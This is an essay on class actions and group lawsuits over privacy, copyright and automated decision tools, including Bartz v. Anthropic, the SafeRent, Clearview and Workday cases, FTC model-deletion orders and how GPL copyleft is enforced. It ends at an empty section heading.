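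If an administrator notifies 1,000 people, about 40 file a claim at the weighted average rate of 4%. Administrators approved 86% of claims, which leaves about 34 people, and recipients cashed 77% of the cheques in cases with a claims process, so about 26 people are paid. This estimate is rough because the averages don't all come from the same cases. When the FTC returns money from its own lawsuits, it usually posts cheques to known customers without requiring a claim form, and 67% of recipients cash them, so about 670 of the 1,000 would be paid. The consumer group Public Citizen concluded, in *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* (2019), that settlements should avoid claim forms wherever possible.

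In AI cases, a developer can identify some people much more easily than others. It has records of its paying subscribers and could refund them automatically, but it has no list of the bloggers whose pages it scraped, so they would have to file claims.

How people learn about a settlement also seems to affect whether they claim. Campaigns that mainly sent a full packet with a claim form by post had an average claims rate of about 10%, compared with 6% for postcards and 3% for email. Postcards with a detachable claim form had about the same rate as the packets. These are correlations, and lawyers may choose email for the kinds of case that few people care about. But the FTC also showed sample emails to people online, and only 38% understood from the inbox view that the message concerned a settlement or refund. Even after seeing the whole email, fewer than half understood this.

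Surprisingly, settlements with larger payments did not have higher claims rates, perhaps because the sums were too small for the difference to matter. Half the settlements offered a median payment of $69 or more. Only 0.01% of the people notified opted out, and 0.0003% objected. People who don't understand a notice won't object to it, so a low number of objections doesn't necessarily show support for a deal, though judges sometimes treat it that way.

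All these figures describe cases that settled, and many don't. The law firm Mayer Brown studied employee and consumer class actions filed in federal court in 2009. Of those that had ended, 33% settled for the whole class, plaintiffs dropped 35%, and judges dismissed 31% on the merits, according to the copy published by the Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby that wants to limit such suits. The study is old and Mayer Brown defends companies against class actions, but by its count most of these classes got nothing.

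### Privacy cases against Facebook and Google

In December 2022 Meta agreed to pay $725 million, a little over two days' revenue, to settle a class action over letting outside companies, including the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, access Facebook users' data. The class contained at least 250 million Americans, nearly everyone in the country who had used Facebook since 2007. About 18 million of them, roughly 7%, submitted valid claims. The lawyers received a quarter of the fund. After appeals, payments averaging about $30 began to arrive in September 2025.

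An earlier Facebook case paid claimants much more. Illinois residents sued over software that recognised faces in their photographs, under a state law that sets damages of $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation without proof of loss. Facebook settled for $650 million. About 22% of the 6.9 million people in the class claimed, and most claimants received about $400. The damages set by law probably explain much of the difference, because they gave Facebook a reason to avoid a trial and removed the need to work out how much money each person's face data was worth.

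Google chose to go to trial over a privacy setting. Users who turned it off believed Google would stop collecting data on what they did in other companies' apps, but Google kept collecting it. In September 2025 a San Francisco jury awarded the class $425.7 million, although its lawyers had asked for $31 billion. That is about $4 for each of the 98 million class members before fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* (2025). Google said it would appeal.

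| Case | Total | Class | Total per member or work | Claims rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook user data | $725 million | At least 250 million people | Under $3 | About 7% |
| Facebook face recognition | $650 million | 6.9 million people | About $94 | About 22% |
| Google privacy switch (jury verdict) | $425.7 million | 98 million people | About $4 | No claims when the jury ruled |
| Anthropic pirated books | $1.5 billion | 482,460 works | About $3,110 | 91.3% of works |

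The face recognition company Clearview AI had too little cash to pay a class whose photographs it had scraped from the internet. In a settlement that a Chicago judge approved in 2025, it instead promised the class a 23% stake, worth about $52 million at the time. Of these cases, this one came closest to giving people a share of an AI company. But the stake gave class members no power over what the company does, and they now gain if a business they objected to succeeds.

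### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books and scanning the printed books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Three weeks later he certified a class of people who owned rights in the pirated books.

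Damages for the 482,460 works on the eventual list would have been about $362 million at the usual statutory minimum of $750 a work. At the $150,000 maximum for wilful copying, they would have been $72 billion, enough to threaten almost any company. Anthropic settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, roughly four times the minimum total and 2% of the maximum. Epoch AI's estimates suggest the company spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every two weeks a year later.

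Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The following sum uses figures from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
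| Reserve for running the settlement | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three named plaintiffs | −$45,000 |
| **Left for the class** | **$1,377,538,692** |
| **Per claimed work (440,490 works)** | **About $3,127** |

If the first payment of $2,203.56 was exactly 70% of the total, as planned, the total would be about $3,148, and interest will add a little. The novelist Courtney Milan did the same calculation, which appears in *Anthropic Settlement Update* on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about publishing scams. Faisal reports that Anthropic owes its last $450 million, plus interest, by about 19 December, because its stock market listing in November brought the deadline forward.

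The lawyers in *Bartz v. Anthropic* first asked for $300 million and then for $187.5 million, or 12.5% of the settlement fund. The judge called the second figure a windfall and used the lodestar method instead, multiplying about $27 million of work by 3.75. This gave $101.6 million, or nearly 6.8% of the fund. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* puts the fee at about $2,953 an hour. The reduction from $187.5 million was worth about $195 for each claimed work. The judge also held back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for how the money was distributed.

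Two law firms she left out of the award appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, as did a class member who objected to the settlement's terms. Payments began despite the appeals. The three named plaintiffs received $15,000 each, although they had asked for $50,000. Graeber told NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) that after two years of travel and lost work he was "much poorer for this settlement". A class action spares most members Olson's free-rider problem, but named plaintiffs still have to bring the case.

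### Why so many claimed

By mid-April 2026, claims covered 91.3% of the listed works. This isn't directly comparable with the FTC's 9%, which counts people. A book counted as claimed if either its author or its publisher filed, and a publisher with thousands of titles was certain to file. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the list, worth about $21 million to the company at $1,500 each. Nobody has published the share of authors who claimed for themselves.

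The administrator also had unusually good addresses, supplied by writers' groups, commercial databases and over 170 publishers. It sent direct notices to 594,945 possible class members, and the notices that didn't bounce covered 99.5% of the works. The lawyers could match people to books because Anthropic's downloads had left a list of titles and registered books have a named owner. A class of anonymous web writers would have had neither advantage.

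The size of the payment must have helped too. The FTC found no link between payment and claims rates, but few of the settlements it studied offered close to $3,000. The high claims rate lowered each payment, since the whole fund goes to claimants. At the FTC's median rate of 9%, the payment would have been almost $32,000 per claimed work.

Only 350 rightsholders, about 0.07% of the people the notices reached, made valid requests to opt out on time. Their requests covered 1,802 works. The opt-out rate was several times that in the FTC's sample. The judge also allowed two late requests, from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke and couldn't read the English notice, and from her nephew and co-author Jordi Castells.

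### Authors against publishers

For novels and academic books, the default splits the money equally between author and publisher, about $1,560 each. An author whose contract has ended can claim the full amount. Writer Beware calls publishers the big winners, and many authors resented sharing the payment at all. According to Faisal, the publisher Wizards of the Coast is giving writers its share, about $1.2 million for some 400 Dungeons & Dragons books.

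Textbook authors have no default split. Kim Pawlak, who runs an association of about 4,000 textbook and academic authors, told the court in October 2026 that many publishers were claiming between 85% and 95% of the money, which would leave the author between $156 and $469 a book. Pawlak added that some of these books were out of print and that their rights might have returned to the authors, who would then be entitled to all the money (Albanese, 2026, *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*).

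If an author and her publisher can't agree, a court-appointed special master decides, and neither side can appeal. But hiring a lawyer to interpret a 20-page contract could easily cost an author more than the disputed sum, while a publisher with thousands of titles can spread the cost of one lawyer over all of them. The class action pooled authors' claims against Anthropic but left each author to deal with her publisher alone. Pawlak is an advocate for one side, and her association hears mostly from people with complaints, but her description of the incentives seems right. She estimates that textbook writers make up about a quarter of the class.

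The administrator of the Anthropic copyright settlement pays for disputed works after the parties settle their dispute, according to the settlement's official website. The Authors Guild and other groups have asked publishers to give up their claims on out-of-print books.

### The books left out

The listed works amount to about 7% of the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded. Many of the copies were duplicates, so the settlement covered a higher share of distinct books, but it still left out a large number.

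A book had to have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent identifier. It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These conditions meant every claim qualified for statutory damages. An author who can't get statutory damages has to prove her actual loss, which for one pirated copy might be the price of the book.

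So authors lost out if their publishers had never registered their work, and many foreign authors had no reason to register in Washington. Some Italian publishers were among those who objected. The judge answered that people outside the class give up nothing and can still sue. That is true, but they would be suing alone, and the lawsuit would cost more than the claim is worth. US law also generally gives copyright owners only three years to sue after discovering the copying.

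### What the authors did not win

Some class members asked Judge Martínez-Olguín to require licensing schemes, make Anthropic credit its sources in Claude's answers, order it to delete its models, or stop it from training on scanned books. She ruled that these requests went "beyond the scope of this Settlement". She could only approve or reject the deal, which gives authors no say in what Anthropic builds.

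The settlement does require one change in conduct. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and every copy made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It can keep its models. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of either library was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If so, the payment is compensation for piracy, although some news reports describe it as payment for training. The lawsuit also made public how Anthropic had obtained its books, but authors gained no right to learn what the company uses next.

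Authors gave up relatively little in return. They released claims about Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed books, but kept all claims about what its models produce and about anything it did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) emphasises that this leaves room for future lawsuits.

Those lawsuits will have to get past Alsup's ruling on fair use. No appeals court reviewed it, because the case settled, and it doesn't bind other judges. But if it is right, a developer can avoid a case like *Bartz* by buying the books it trains on. One copy of each of the 482,460 works at $30 would cost about $14.5 million, or roughly 1% of what Anthropic paid, plus the cost of scanning. The authors would get their usual royalty on a single sale. So the settlement gives developers a strong reason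 to avoid pirate libraries but hardly any reason to buy a licence.

### Why a class action can't easily license the future

Class members could get more from a settlement that let the developer keep using their books in return for continuing royalties. Google tried this after the Authors Guild and several publishers sued it in 2005 for scanning library books and showing short extracts in search results. Under the revised settlement of 2009, Google would have paid $60 to $300 for each book it had already scanned. It could then have sold access to whole books, giving the copyright owners 63% of the revenue through a new registry. The deal would have covered everyone in the class who didn't opt out.

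In March 2011 Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement. He reasoned that the lawsuit was about scanning and extracts, but the settlement would have let Google sell complete books, which it had never done and nobody had sued over. A class action can't easily be used to set up a new business with the property of people who have said nothing. Chin also objected to treating silence as consent, since copyright law normally requires anyone who wants to use a book to ask first. About 6,800 class members had opted out, and many foreign authors complained that they had barely heard of the deal.

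He was also worried about competition. Many old books are "orphans", meaning that nobody can find their copyright owners. Google would have gained a licence to sell them, while a rival that copied the same books could still be sued. A court-approved licence to train AI on every book in a class would raise the same problem by favouring the developer that happened to be sued.

Chin suggested that the parties make the settlement opt-in, which would have solved most of these problems but left a much smaller catalogue. The parties never agreed on a new version. The publishers settled separately, and in 2013 Chin ruled that Google's scanning was fair use. The authors in the class received nothing, so holding out for a better deal cost them money.

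Supporters of the rejected deal could fairly say that it offered a continuing income and gave readers access to millions of forgotten books. Nordic extended licences work similarly, but there a parliament has decided that authors who do not object can be treated as consenting, and has set safeguards. Chin thought Congress should decide such questions. The release in *Bartz* was narrow and covered only past claims, which Martínez-Olguín treated as a reason to approve the settlement. That limit protects authors from losing future rights, but it also prevents a class action from selling those rights.

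### Arbitration and certification

Many users can't bring a class action because they agreed not to when they signed up. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and companies usually combine it with a ban on group claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over a $30.22 charge on phones advertised as free, an amount few people would go to arbitration over. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal law protects such clauses even where a state considers them unfair.

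OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included an arbitration clause, with a short period in which new users can opt out. Facebook's and Google's main terms sent disputes to California courts, which is one reason the privacy cases could go ahead. An author who has never opened an account with a developer hasn't agreed to arbitrate, so these clauses mostly don't affect copyright cases.

Lawyers can partly counter arbitration clauses by filing thousands of individual claims at once. If the contract makes the company pay most of the arbitration fees, this can cost it millions before anyone hears the first claim. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after about 75,000 users of its Echo speakers filed claims. Companies have responded by requiring arbitrators to handle similar claims in batches, as OpenAI does.

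Even when people can go to court, a judge must certify the class before a class action can go ahead on behalf of everyone in it. In 2025, a judge refused to certify a class in a case about Google's Chrome browser because users might have understood differently what they had consented to. In *Bartz*, Alsup certified only part of what the plaintiffs wanted. He refused a class for Books3, another pirated collection, because its records were too poor to show reliably which books it contained.

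Claims about training could be harder to certify than claims about piracy. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, because they hadn't shown that its models harmed the market for their books. The decision bound only those 13, because he had not certified a class, and he thought other authors with better evidence might often win. But if fair use depends on harm to the market, a court may have to ask whether AI hurts cookbooks as much as romance novels, and those individual questions could easily outweigh the ones the class shares. The piracy claim avoided this problem because Anthropic had treated every book on the list the same way.

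### Collective suits in Britain and the Netherlands

English courts have a much older rule that lets one person represent others with "the same interest" in a claim. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, used it to sue Google for tracking about four million iPhone users without their consent in 2011 and 2012. He proposed the same sum for each user, perhaps £750, or about £3 billion in total. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). It held that British data protection law compensated people for damage or distress, and that Lloyd hadn't tried to show what any individual had suffered.

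The court did leave open a two-stage process, in which a representative could first ask the court to declare that the company broke the law, and each person could then claim damages. But the first stage produces no money, so an investor has little reason to fund it, and few people would bother to claim damages in the second.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case over an image generator, the High Court in London refused in January 2025 to let a company representing one photographer sue alongside Getty for about 50,000 others who had licensed their pictures to the agency. The court couldn't tell who belonged to the group without first deciding disputed questions, such as whose pictures Stability AI had used in training. The lawyers in *Bartz* built their class around a list of files they got from Anthropic during discovery, but the photographers would have needed similar information from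 Stability AI before they could start.

Britain has allowed opt-out suits for damages since 2015, but only for breaches of competition law. In 2024 the Competition Appeal Tribunal let the legal academic Liza Lovdahl Gormsen sue Meta for more than £2 billion on behalf of over 40 million Facebook users. She argues that Meta abused its dominance by demanding too much data in return for its service. Users of AI models could try the same argument, but they would have to show that a developer dominates its market, which is difficult while the leading developer changes every few months. Payouts can also be a small fraction of the claim. A suit that initially sought £14 billion from Mastercard settled for £200 million.

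Dutch law is broader. Since 2020 a foundation or association can claim damages for a whole group on almost any legal ground. Dutch residents are included unless they opt out, while people abroad normally have to opt in. The foundation or association must have independent supervision, enough money to run the case and enough support from the people it claims to represent.

That last condition nearly ended a case against Oracle and Salesforce over online tracking. The foundation behind it, The Privacy Collective, had collected about 75,000 clicks on a support button on its website without recording names. In 2021 an Amsterdam court dismissed the case because it couldn't tell who had clicked. An appeals court let the case continue in 2024. The requirement makes it harder for lawyers to invent a client, as critics accuse American class counsel of doing, but it also slows cases down. Dutch courts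 have spent years deciding whether foundations may sue before considering what the companies did.

### Pending cases against AI developers

Some authors are bringing more class actions against AI developers in late 2026. The largest, by authors including John Grisham and George R. R. Martin against OpenAI and Microsoft, is still pending in New York, where a judge is handling it together with lawsuits by newspapers. Authors have also filed proposed class actions against Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce and Databricks, and visual artists have sued Stability AI and Midjourney. A proposed class has much less leverage than a certified one, so the remaining certification decisions will matter almost as much as the rulings on fair use.

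Authors can also leave the class and sue separately. Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out of *Bartz*, including Esquivel and Castells, have filed a group of joined lawsuits. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, had already sued six AI companies with several other authors. He avoided a class action, arguing that class settlements let developers settle valuable claims for too little. In November 2026, according to Faisal, another group of authors sued six companies, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries.

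The owners of 1,802 works opted out of the settlement on time, giving up about $5.6 million in total. If they win in court, statutory damages for those works would range from $1.35 million to $270 million, before legal costs. Established authors with registered books and lawyers willing to work for a share of the winnings can take that risk. If many of them opt out of future classes, those classes will lose some of their strongest claims, and the remaining members will have less bargaining power.

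## Case reports: orders that changed how a system is run

Judge Martínez-Olguín turned down authors who wanted the *Bartz* settlement to include changes to Claude. Group lawsuits have had more success changing simpler automated systems, such as one that scored rental applicants.

### SafeRent and housing vouchers

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women in Massachusetts, had housing vouchers, through which a public agency would pay most of their rent, but landlords turned them down because of their scores from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the scores ranged from 200 to 800, were based heavily on credit history and eviction records, and did not account for vouchers. For example, a tenant with a $1,500 monthly voucher for a $2,000 flat owes only $500 a month, but SafeRent would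 score her as if she owed the full rent.

The two women and a local non-profit, the Community Action Agency of Somerville, sued in May 2022 under the federal Fair Housing Act and a Massachusetts law. They relied on "disparate impact", the theory that a rule that looks neutral can be illegal if it hurts a protected group more than others without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended it to. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that SafeRent argued it wasn't liable because landlords made the final decision. The US Justice Department supported the plaintiffs on this point, and in July 2023 the judge let the main claims go ahead.

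SafeRent settled eight months later for up to $2.275 million, of which the lawyers received $1.1 million. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) also changed SafeRent's product for five years. Landlords who use its "affordable" scoring model now get an applicant's records without a score or a recommendation to accept or decline. Landlords who use its other models get a score only if they certify that the applicant has no voucher. The terms do not limit these changes to Massachusetts, although the class came from that state.

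SafeRent may score voucher holders again if the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, finds the new score valid for them. The group is unlikely to be lenient, because in 2024 it helped bring a complaint against Tenant Turner, whose software let landlords limit voucher holders' ability to book viewings online (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026). SafeRent and the class lawyers can agree on a different examiner.

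The settlement has gaps. SafeRent doesn't have to check a landlord's certification, and it can still pass on ordinary credit scores, which also ignore vouchers. A landlord can read the records and reject the applicant, or buy a score from a rival company. In late 2025 the National Consumer Law Center (2025), which had represented the plaintiffs, was still complaining that landlords automatically reject people based on screening scores.

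### Houston's teachers

In the early 2010s the Houston school district rated its teachers partly with a formula owned by the software company SAS. The formula compared pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier results, and attributed the difference to the teacher. SAS kept the details secret, so a teacher who lost her job over a low score couldn't check the calculation. The district said it couldn't correct one teacher's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores.

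The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 with several of its members. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all. But he let them go to trial on a claim of due process, the constitutional right to a fair chance to contest a government decision that takes away something valuable, such as a permanent job. The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores while the scores could not be verified, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. It also set up an advisory panel of teachers and officials on evaluation, which gave teachers a small say in later systems.

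A due process claim also succeeded in Idaho, where the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought a class action for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities after a state formula cut many of their care budgets. Their lawyers discovered that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of errors before building the formula. In 2016 a judge ruled that the system was unconstitutional, and the state agreed to replace it. Claims like this are hard to bring against a company, because the constitutional right to due process restrains governments. It would apply to a city that used a chatbot to decide who gets benefits, but not to the chatbot's developer.

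### Two settlements with Clearview AI

Clearview's customers upload a photograph of a stranger, and its software finds other pictures of the same person online. In 2020, the ACLU and five other groups, including ones that work with survivors of sexual violence and with sex workers, sued the company in Illinois. They sued under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires private companies to get consent before collecting data on people's faces. The Facebook face recognition settlement came from the same law.

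The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, signed in May 2022, permanently bans Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database. Clearview also agreed not to serve police or other state and local agencies in Illinois for five years. People in Illinois can send Clearview a photograph and ask it to block their face from search results. The settlement provided $250,000 for the plaintiffs' lawyers but no damages for anyone.

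A settlement can restrict a company more than a court could. ASIS International's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business* quotes a legal adviser to Illinois police chiefs, who pointed out that the ACLU couldn't have got the same result by suing the state, because the privacy law exempts government. The law protects only people in Illinois, but the ban on private customers is national because Clearview agreed to it.

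Other terms of the settlement did less than they seemed to. Clearview had to delete its old face data, but the agreement let it create the same data again, and the ACLU acknowledged that the company might already have done so. Clearview had also stopped selling to private customers before it signed, so the settlement only prevents it from returning to that business. That is still useful, since shops and banks would probably pay for the service. The ban on sales to Illinois agencies ends in May 2027.

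In July 2026 an appeals court cancelled the approval of the class action settlement that promised people in Clearview's database a 23% stake in the company. Each class member in Illinois would have received ten shares of the fund, those in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026) explains that nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would have received one share, so the court couldn't tell whether the split was fair. All eight original class representatives had rejected the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them.

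The deal put no limits on how Clearview runs its business. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that the two class members who appealed, represented by Public Citizen, objected to this, as did a group of states, which wanted at least a nationwide opt-out. The judges disagreed because they thought Clearview would never have agreed to give up its business model, and that the ACLU's settlement had already weakened the class's best arguments for a court order.

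Some lawyers for the original representatives had suggested a settlement that limited Clearview's conduct and gave the class no money, with the available cash going to legal fees. The lead lawyers chose the stake, which would have paid them only if the class got paid. Limits on conduct might have been worth more to people who wanted Clearview to stop using their faces, but a few dollars each and a chance of more could easily appeal to someone who had never heard of the company.

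### Mobley v. Workday

The largest pending case of this kind concerns software that sorts job applications. Derek Mobley, who had applied for jobs through Workday's system, sued the company in 2023, and applicants over forty later joined him. They had applied for hundreds of jobs and been rejected almost every time without an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, which can compare a résumé with a job advert, measure how well an application fits, and suggest people who have applied before.

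The plaintiffs say the software disadvantages Black, female, older and disabled applicants, and they also rely on disparate impact. To prove disparate impact, they need to compare results between groups. If the software recommended 30 of every 100 white applicants but only 20 of every 100 Black applicants, the rate for Black applicants would be two-thirds of the rate for white applicants. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign.

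Getting those figures has been difficult. Under Workday's contracts, employers own the data about applicants, so in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday couldn't be forced to hand it over (CDF Labor Law, *AI Hiring Litigation*, 2026). But when the plaintiffs had asked employers for the data, some had told them to get it from Workday. The judge also let Workday keep its own bias tests secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday had mentioned in a public fact sheet that it did such tests, but the judge didn't think this obliged it to reveal the results. Workday did have to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

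Most of the rulings on the law have gone the plaintiffs' way. Judge Rita Lin held in early 2026 that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age, according to HR Dive. In June she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there (Maatman and colleagues, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal before the end of the case. She has also criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers, saying in January that the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

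The court has not finally decided whether the applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed a "collective action" for age discrimination claims, which, unlike a class action, covers only people who sign up, and more than 15,000 have. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to undo that decision and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which the company says would include millions of people (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). It argues that it is only a vendor, that two different companies built the tools, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to use them. In 2025, however, Judge Lin thought that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations (Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward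 as Age Claim Class Action*). A hearing is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Nearly four years of litigation have therefore produced no order to change the software. The plaintiffs can't expect much help from the federal government. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact when they enforce civil rights laws. Even before that, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had filed a brief supporting Mobley but had never sued over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

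### Orders to delete models

The FTC has gone further than any of these private groups by ordering companies to destroy models as well as data. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which include breaking a promise about privacy. The photo storage app Ever told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, but it was on by default for most users. Its owner, Everalbum, used their photographs to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. A 2021 order required the company to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, the face data it had collected without consent, and every model it had developed with users' photographs.

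The FTC had first made such a demand of Cambridge Analytica in 2019, and again in 2022 over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security, because its cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and ordered it to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them.

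Deletion orders rest on the idea that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it had no right to. If it had to delete only the photographs, it could keep the model it had trained on them. But a deletion order hurts a company only if it still needs the model. Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said its latest model used none of the Ever photographs, and Rite Aid had switched off its system in 2020. Similarly, Houston's school board had let its contract with SAS lapse a year before the union's settlement. Of the private cases above, only SafeRent clearly had to change a product it was still selling in the disputed form.

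### Who checks

| Order | How long it lasts | Who can enforce it | Public evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRent | Five years, ending by March 2030 | Class lawyers, through the court | None in the court record by May 2025 |
| Clearview (ACLU) | No end date for private customers; until May 2027 for Illinois agencies | The six groups, through the court | An appeals court's description of its customers |
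| Houston teachers | While scores can't be verified | The union | The district had already dropped the scores |
| Everalbum (FTC) | 20 years | The FTC | Sworn statements to the FTC, not routinely published |

SafeRent's main duty is to certify to the class lawyers that it has made the changes. The settlement doesn't require an outside audit or a public report, and the lawyers have no continuing income from the case to pay for checks. A tenant is unlikely to notice a violation, because she doesn't see the report her landlord receives. The evidence of compliance is slightly better for Clearview. The appeals judges wrote in 2026 that its only customers since the ACLU settlement, if not earlier, had been government agencies and their contractors. But the judges weren't investigating whether it had obeyed the order, and they probably relied on what the parties told them.

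The FTC is better placed to enforce its orders, which usually last 20 years. Companies must report to it, and it can seek fines for violations. But new commissioners can cancel an order. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, citing the Trump administration's policy on AI. The ACLU's injunction against Clearview doesn't depend on who is president. Courts can also appoint a monitor to check compliance, as some people have proposed for AI developers, but they didn't appoint one for SafeRent or Clearview.

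Nobody seems to have counted all the group lawsuits over automated decisions, and the published record mostly covers the suits that changed something, so it is consistent with a success rate of either 5% or 50%. The Workday case is useful partly because people began following it before its outcome was known.

### Could the same methods change a general-purpose model?

The successful private cases all relied on a law that closely fitted the complaint. In Clearview, for example, Illinois residents could claim fixed damages under the state's privacy law, while people in most other states had only an untested claim that Clearview had unfairly enriched itself. Most harms from a general-purpose model fall under no such law. A voice actor in Illinois might use the privacy law against a developer that collected her voiceprint, but someone who dislikes how a chatbot talks about her religion probably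 has no claim.

They also involved something that a system did to an identifiable person, such as a rejected application, a dismissal or a match to her face. A chatbot that gives slightly worse advice to millions of people leaves no such record of what it did to any one of them. The effect on a person is much clearer when a company uses a model to make a decision about them. If a landlord pasted applications into ChatGPT and asked it to rank them, the Fair Housing Act would apply to the landlord as it does with any other method. OpenAI could then make SafeRent's argument that it only supplied a tool, and its argument would be stronger because, unlike SafeRent, it didn't design its product to judge tenants. A company that built a tenant-scoring service on OpenAI's model would be a much easier target.

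The defendants could also give up one part of their business and keep the rest. SafeRent still sells scores for tenants without vouchers, and Clearview still sells to the police outside Illinois. A frontier developer could similarly forbid landlords to use its model for scoring tenants and have the model refuse obvious requests. These restrictions would cost the developer almost nothing, so a group with a good claim might well win them. Deleting the whole model would cost far more, and a judge would probably find it disproportionate, especially if the unlawful data made up a tiny part of the training set. Still, if a developer trained on users' conversations after promising not to, the FTC could ask for the same remedy it imposed on Everalbum.

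Outside validation would be harder to apply to general-purpose models. The National Fair Housing Alliance can check whether one score works for one group of tenants. A general-purpose model can give a different ranking if the landlord rewords the question, and the developer will probably have replaced it within a year. A developer could also copy Workday and have its lawyers run the tests, which might keep the results from the people suing it. An order about a use, such as scoring tenants, would still apply when a new model came out, unlike approval of a particular model. But the order would bind only the developer that signed it, and a landlord could switch to an open-weight model.

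## Enforcement histories: open source foundations

The SafeRent lawyers have no funding for long-term checks, but open source foundations have monitored companies since around 1990, on small budgets and mostly without suing. They have a fairly narrow task, checking whether a company that ships free software also passes on the source code.

### How copyleft works

Programmers write source code, which people can read and change. A compiler turns it into executable code, which a machine can run but people can hardly read. If a company ships only the executable code, its customers can use the program but not fix or alter it. Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF) in 1985, wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL) to prevent this. Version 2 (GPLv2), released in 1991, still covers Linux, the core of the operating system in Android phones, most web servers and many smart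 televisions.

GPLv2 lets anyone run a program and change it privately without any obligation. But a company that distributes the executable must include either the complete source code or a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it to anyone who asks. The license defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", plus the scripts that control compilation and installation. The company must also share any changes it has built into the program.

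A manufacturer that sells televisions running a modified version of Linux must offer its customers the source code under the GPL. An AI developer could use the same modified Linux to answer questions from a billion people without having to offer them the code, because no copy of Linux leaves its data centres. The FSF closed this gap in a separate licence, the Affero GPL (AGPL), which requires a company that modifies a program and lets people use it over a network to offer them the source code. Far fewer projects use the AGPL than the GPL, and some companies, including Google, forbid their staff to use software under it.

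Training a model on GPL code usually doesn't trigger the duty either, because the copying happens inside the developer's own systems. If the training is fair use, the developer doesn't need the licence. The duty could still arise if the developer publishes a model's weights and they contain memorised code, or if a coding assistant gives a user a long passage of GPL code word for word. Even then, it's unclear what the developer would have to share, because the preferred form for modifying a model might be its weights, its training data or both.

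### Private requests and early lawsuits

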